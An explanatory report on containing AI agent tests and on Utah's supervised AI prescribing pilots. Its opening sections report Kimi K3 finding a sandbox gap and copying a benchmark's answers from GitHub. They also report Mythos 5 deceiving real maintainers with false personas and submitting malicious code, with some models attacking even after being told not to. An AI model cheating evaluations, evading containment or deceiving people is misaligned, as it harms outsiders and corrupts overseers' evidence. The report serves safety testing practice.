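Frontier Security, an AI security company, used AISI's freely available testing software to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the model explored its network and found that the sandbox blocked most websites but not GitHub. The model then downloaded the test's public files from GitHub and read the solution. GitHub was on the sandbox's list of sites approved for maintaining software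 packages, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026). Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper.

The headline of The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) overstates the case, but the article makes clear that the model did not hack anyone. Kimi K3 used ordinary commands on a route that the sandbox allowed. Frontier said it had not meant to enable internet access, and questioned whether the model had adequate internal safeguards. AISI blamed the set-up, and eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes the reply that users are responsible for configuring the software.

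AISI is right that the fault lies with the tester, who has to check what the sandbox lets through. Frontier still learned that Kimi K3 took the answers when it could have solved the problem. Anyone who looked only at the score would have credited the model with a skill it had not shown.

### Four ways to limit an open test

A tester who wants some of the realism without the exposure has several options.

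| Option | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet | The agent can try anything, including deceiving people, without reaching anyone | Real reactions, and natural behaviour if the agent sees through the simulation |
| Approved destinations only | Real downloads from real sites | Tools that nobody thought to allow |
| Live monitoring | Full access | Certainty, because a reviewer may notice a message after the agent has sent it |
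| Written scope | Full access, at almost no cost | Knowledge of what the agent does when nobody has set limits |

AISI has since studied the attack using a simulated internet. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run just before the agent submitted its code, with a second model imitating the internet. Six of seven models frequently went ahead with the attack, although they said, when asked separately, that it would harm real people. The simulation let the researchers learn this without putting anyone outside AISI at risk.

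The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it was too aware of the simulation. A simulated internet may therefore work worst on the newest models, which testers most need to understand. AISI did use simulations in a separate September study of Astra, which found that it made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

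Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as fake. Mythos 5 supports this advice, because in the original run it called the real maintainers "personas". In later questioning, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

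A list of approved destinations is easier to build than a convincing copy of the internet, but approving a whole website allows too much. If AISI had allowed only GitHub, the list would have blocked Tor and the emails to the maintainers, but the agent could still have submitted its malicious code, which it did through GitHub. Read-only access would have prevented that submission but would not have stopped Kimi K3, which needed only to read. The safest version is a store of specific tools that staff have copied in advance and agents can't write to. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since an agent that wants a tool outside the store has to ask for it or manage without.

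Live monitoring gives up the least realism and works well for slow attacks. The run against the software project took more than a day, so a reviewer who checked every hour could have stopped it early. But an email reaches a real person at once, so the monitor has to hold requests like this before they leave. That makes the internet slower and less natural for the agent.

Written limits help, but they are not enough protection by themselves. In the simulated reruns, researchers edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on. The model attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi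 and colleagues point out that such a limit would normally be in the instructions, where it might influence the model more. The Australian government's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

None of the four is enough alone, but they can be used together. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes putting one boundary inside another. Testers can relax safeguards in the inner sandbox to observe the agent, as long as the outer boundary still prevents harm to anyone else. The outer boundary's controls can be simple, because a rule that blocks the public internet works without any understanding of the agent's plan. AISI had an inner boundary that protected AISI itself but no outer boundary to protect everyone else, and it had also switched off the misuse filters.

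If an agent escapes the inner sandbox but an outer boundary still contains it, Lu would let staff keep watching, for research as well as safety, to see whether it looks for another way out or recruits other agents. The monitor reports to people through a separate channel so that the agent doesn't see its findings and change its behaviour. Staff must stop the run if it could affect real systems or people, exceeds the agreed limits, or becomes too hard to monitor.

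Lu gives no measurements of how well this arrangement works, and an outer boundary can have gaps too. The case for it is still strong, because stopping a run can't undo what an agent has already done outside. AISI ended its tests within an hour but needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left on the site.

AISI has adopted much of this approach. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it could resume most of its testing. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's hacking tests at the time but no longer is. AISI now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, according to its *Investigating alignment failures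 in AISI’s incident* (2026).

### Duties to people outside the test

The maintainers took part in AISI's experiment without their knowledge or consent. A university researcher who wanted to deceive strangers with false identities would normally need an ethics committee's approval. AISI's staff didn't plan any deception, but they gave persistent agents the means to deceive people and didn't instruct them not to. The effect on the maintainers was much the same as if staff had planned it.

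The connection check that would have exposed Anthropic's mistake would have found AISI's internet access working as planned. The tester's own checklist therefore needs an ethical item, which asks who outside the organisation the agent could affect and what justifies exposing them. Answering it properly takes several decisions:

- Does the test need outsiders at all? AISI's agents had internet access to download tools, which doesn't require the ability to send emails or open accounts.
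- Could people take part knowingly? A tester could pay programmers to maintain a decoy project and tell them that some contributors may be AI agents. That would also give better evidence of whether such an attack fools people, though participants who expect a trick will be warier than usual.
- When does the approval expire? A new model should trigger a new decision, since AISI's mistake was to keep relying on one that it had made for weaker models.
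- Who tells the people affected, and how soon? They may need to change passwords or remove code before the tester has finished investigating.

AISI did better on the last of these than on the others. Before publishing its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm, it told GitHub, worked with the site to notify the users the model had contacted, and approached other affected parties.

Both the tester and the developer should answer these questions. AISI needed the developers' permission to run its tests without misuse filters, and a developer can withhold it until the tester shows that the agent can't reach outsiders. After the incident, OpenAI said it would assess outside testers' requests for internet access and their conditions for stopping a test.

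Tests at ordinary companies can also expose outsiders to harm. If the kitchenware shop tests its refund agent on copies of real orders with a working email account, the agent could respond to an invented fraud case by emailing an accusation to a real customer. The shop can prevent this by replacing every customer's email address with one of its own, and the test will still require the agent to write the email.

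## Utah's supervised trials of AI prescribing

Utah lets companies try AI prescribing under supervision that loosens in stages. These trials are sandboxes only in the regulatory sense, because the systems deal with real patients from the first day. The patients sign up, unlike the programmers AISI's agents deceived, and at first a doctor checks every prescription before it goes out.

### What the state permits

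Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can waive a state rule for one AI product, or adjust how the rule applies, initially for up to 12 months. The agency that regulates the field, usually the Division of Professional Licensing in medicine, must also sign the agreement. The office's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires a demo or test environment that officials can attack before anyone signs.

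Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot, runs the first prescribing trial. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise prescription renewals, and it relaxed parts of the telehealth rules. It also promised not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that the AI handled, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. Privacy law still applies, and patients keep their right to sue.

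In return, Doctronic reports every month how many requests the AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed with it and what users complained about. It also supplies a random sample of cases. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only if it "becomes aware" of the harm. The state can end the agreement at any time.

### Doctronic's renewals

A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The AI checks pharmacy records for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, other medicines and recent health changes. It then renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. It can renew about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

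Doctronic's evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. Treating urgent-care patients is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months, so the study gave little support for the use the state was about to allow.

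The agreement has three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision afterwards. In the third phase, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, all from the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

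Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would have renewed 72. A doctor would have questioned six or seven of those, and about two would have satisfied neither doctor. The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor, because only the cases that the first doctor questioned got a second opinion. A second review of the approved cases might have found mistakes that the first doctor missed. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected. If the AI didn't ask about a kidney problem, the doctor might not have known there was one.

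Some of these disagreements are ordinary differences of opinion. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. It also lists third-party checks of the data and better access to patients' records among the improvements to the pilot.

The AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals were unnecessary. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but it could also raise the error rate in the borderline cases that the system previously referred. Doctors' approvals of the old version shouldn't count towards moving the retuned version to the next phase.

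### Security and the doctors' objections

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside red-teamers found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. That view is reasonable up to a point, because someone who tricks the system should still be unable to get a controlled drug. The office also admitted that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

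The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained on 20 April that it had learned of the agreement late, and Fierce Healthcare reports that it called for an immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledged the next day that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the complaint. The pilot continued, with a doctor still authorising every renewal, and the Board now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office.

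The American College of Physicians objected to the planned later phases, in which renewals go out without a doctor's prior approval. It argued in a joint letter that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The College is right, because two doctors and an AI can all agree on a renewal that later harms the patient. The measure is still useful, because a low agreement rate would be a good reason to stop.

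The state has since tightened the requirements for leaving the first phase. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The state also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache medicine butalbital from the list.

Counting prescriptions separately for each drug group is a big improvement. Suppose only five of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners. Even if the AI got all five right, its error rate for blood thinners could still have been as high as 45% (the 95% upper confidence bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/5)). With 250 correct prescriptions in the group, the bound falls to 1.2%. However, Doctronic says many people return for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may come from many fewer than 250 people. A mistake about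 one person's history can affect all of that person's renewals.

### Nolla's new prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a one-year trial in which an AI issues new prescriptions. This is harder than renewing existing prescriptions because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face. The AI recommends a treatment and follows up every week.

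The state limited the AI to low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe any oral drug, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne medicine. It must also turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. By that figure, clinicians would have changed up to one recommendation in 25. Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that the pilot is "just a chance to do it live". This understates the pilot's value, because Nolla can learn from live use what its earlier cases left out.

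The table compares the stages for Doctronic and Legion Health, which has a similar trial for some psychiatric drugs. The figures for Legion come from TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Prescribe new acne treatments for the skin |
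| A doctor approves each prescription first | 250 patients (now 250 prescriptions per drug group) | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | About 500 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10%, monthly | Ongoing | Weekly |
| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the signed agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95% |

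Accounts of Nolla's stages conflict, which matters because a gate works better when everyone involved can look up the same rule. KSL reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, while some coverage says it ends at the 500th patient overall. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's FAQ describes weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. The FAQ also says two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage.

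Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds. That doesn't make it the worst system, since the tasks differ and a threshold can distort the agreement rate. If two doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a company can reach 98% only by sending every debatable case to a human, which is good practice, or by having reviewers who seldom object, which is automation bias. The agreement rate would be the same in both cases.

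### What the stages can detect

If the first 100 patients have no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, by the 3/n rule. After 500 patients without one, the upper bound is about 0.6%. At that rate, if 20,000 people then used Nolla's app, up to about 120 of them could get a seriously wrong prescription.

Even these bounds assume that the reviewers spot every serious error. If they spot only half, the bound for 100 patients doubles to 6%. If two independent reviewers each catch 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. Nolla could measure its reviewers' accuracy by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue during the first stage, when a doctor must still approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Someone would have to remove any that the reviewers missed.

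The second stage can't prevent a prescribing error, because doctors review prescriptions afterwards, but it can limit how long a patient uses the wrong drug. If a patient gets an unsuitable cream on Monday, a doctor can contact them on Tuesday, before it has done much harm. A weekly review would leave them using it for several more days. The same delay could be far more serious with a blood thinner that interacts with another medicine, so reviewing afterwards is easier to justify for Nolla's drugs than for some of Doctronic's.

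Sampling, the last stage, works well for detecting a general decline in a system but poorly for finding rare mistakes. If one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong, 10,000 prescriptions would contain about ten such errors. A random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample, the minimum under Doctronic's agreement, would miss them all about 60% of the time. Companies should therefore also review some cases that look risky, such as patients who take many medicines.

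The state's rules have two features that any staged launch could copy. A company that misses a benchmark can't move to the next stage, however much time has passed. And in pilots like Nolla's, a critical failure or severe reaction must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to reviewing every prescription. The plans for many staged launches, including Anthropic's limited pilot of its browser agent, mainly cover how to move forward. The kitchenware shop should decide in advance what would make its refund agent go back to asking for approval.

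### Harms that a clean record can hide

A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 6% chance of appearing among 600 patients. Even if it did appear, nobody could tell from one case whether the AI had made a mistake or the patient had been unlucky.

Harm that develops slowly is also hard to detect. An AI could keep renewing a blood-pressure drug that has stopped working, and the patient might feel fine for years. A chatbot can't take a blood-pressure reading, so it must rely on what the patient reports. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises related worries about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

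A patient who stops answering Nolla's weekly questions may have clear skin, may have lost interest, or may be at another clinic with a bad rash. If the company leaves these patients out of its results, the system will look better than it is. Doctronic has the same problem with harm it never learns about. Both companies could phone a random sample of the patients they lose touch with, which would be cheap at this scale.

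Nolla's narrow drug list largely rules out the worst harms, so its trial doesn't depend on its data to do so. A face cream can irritate the skin, but it is much less likely than a blood thinner to cause internal bleeding, even if the AI chooses badly. Like the $100 cap on the shop's refunds, the list works only if the software enforces it. Doctronic's longer list offers less of this protection, so its trial needs stronger evidence from patients.

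The list can't prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the cream may be harmless, but the real disease goes untreated. The exclusions are less reliable than the list. The system can refuse to prescribe isotretinoin every time, but it can exclude a pregnant patient only if she knows she is pregnant and says so.

### Consent, liability and fair treatment

A clean safety record can't establish that patients gave informed consent. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how their data will be used and where to complain, and patients must acknowledge this before they start. The required disclosures don't include how often doctors disagree with the AI, or whether a doctor will see the prescription before the pharmacy does. Most patients would probably want to know whether a doctor will see it first, and the answer changes as the trial advances.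 Consent also means less when a patient has run out of pills and can't get an appointment.

The route to a human is better. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send a Doctronic renewal back to one. The state treats a handover as the tool working correctly and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. Nolla must offer free consultations with a doctor around the clock. Testers still need to check that somebody answers at three in the morning, which they can do by calling.

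On liability, the state's FAQ says that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, that the company must carry insurance or cover the risk itself, and that patients can still sue for malpractice. It also says that the licensing standards for the responsible doctors are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement, in which the Division promises not to discipline a doctor simply for being the named prescriber. The written standards may be the same, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of them in the new case of AI prescribing. An injured patient could still seek compensation, but the doctor named on the prescription might face no professional consequences.

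Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs federal review. Utah answers that its agreements affect only state rules, which is true but doesn't settle her question.

The numbers are least useful for judging whether patients are treated fairly. The first patients are people with a smartphone who are willing to pay for a skin-care app, and they may differ from those who come later. Suppose ten of the first 100 have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see in a photo. Even with no errors among those ten, the error rate for people like them could be as high as 26%, although the upper bound for the whole group is 3%. Nolla could reduce this problem by recruiting patients with different skin tones and reporting results for each group. Fadul hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as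 13. Testing for these younger patients should start again at the first stage, because results from adults don't cover them.

Some people won't appear in the results. Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's service may not work for patients who lack internet access or are uncomfortable with technology, though rural access was one of the company's main arguments for the trial. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the office asks applicants which vulnerable groups could use a product and how it would affect equity. But the office planned to collect safety data first and data on particular patient populations in later phases. By then doctors will be checking fewer prescriptions, so errors that mostly affect one group will be harder to find.

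### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, required each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2026, alone or jointly with other states. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act's timetable in November 2025, so that date may have moved. The terms are similar to Utah's. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for damage to other people.

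The EU AI Act has separate rules for testing some high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. A regulator must approve the plan, and the test can last up to six months, with a possible six-month extension. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time. As adopted, these rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, while AI that counts as a medical device must also meet EU rules for device trials.

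They also require that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, a condition missing from Utah's agreement with Doctronic. Nolla's patients can stop using a cream if a doctor rejects it the next day, but a Doctronic patient who stops taking a blood thinner may already have started bleeding.
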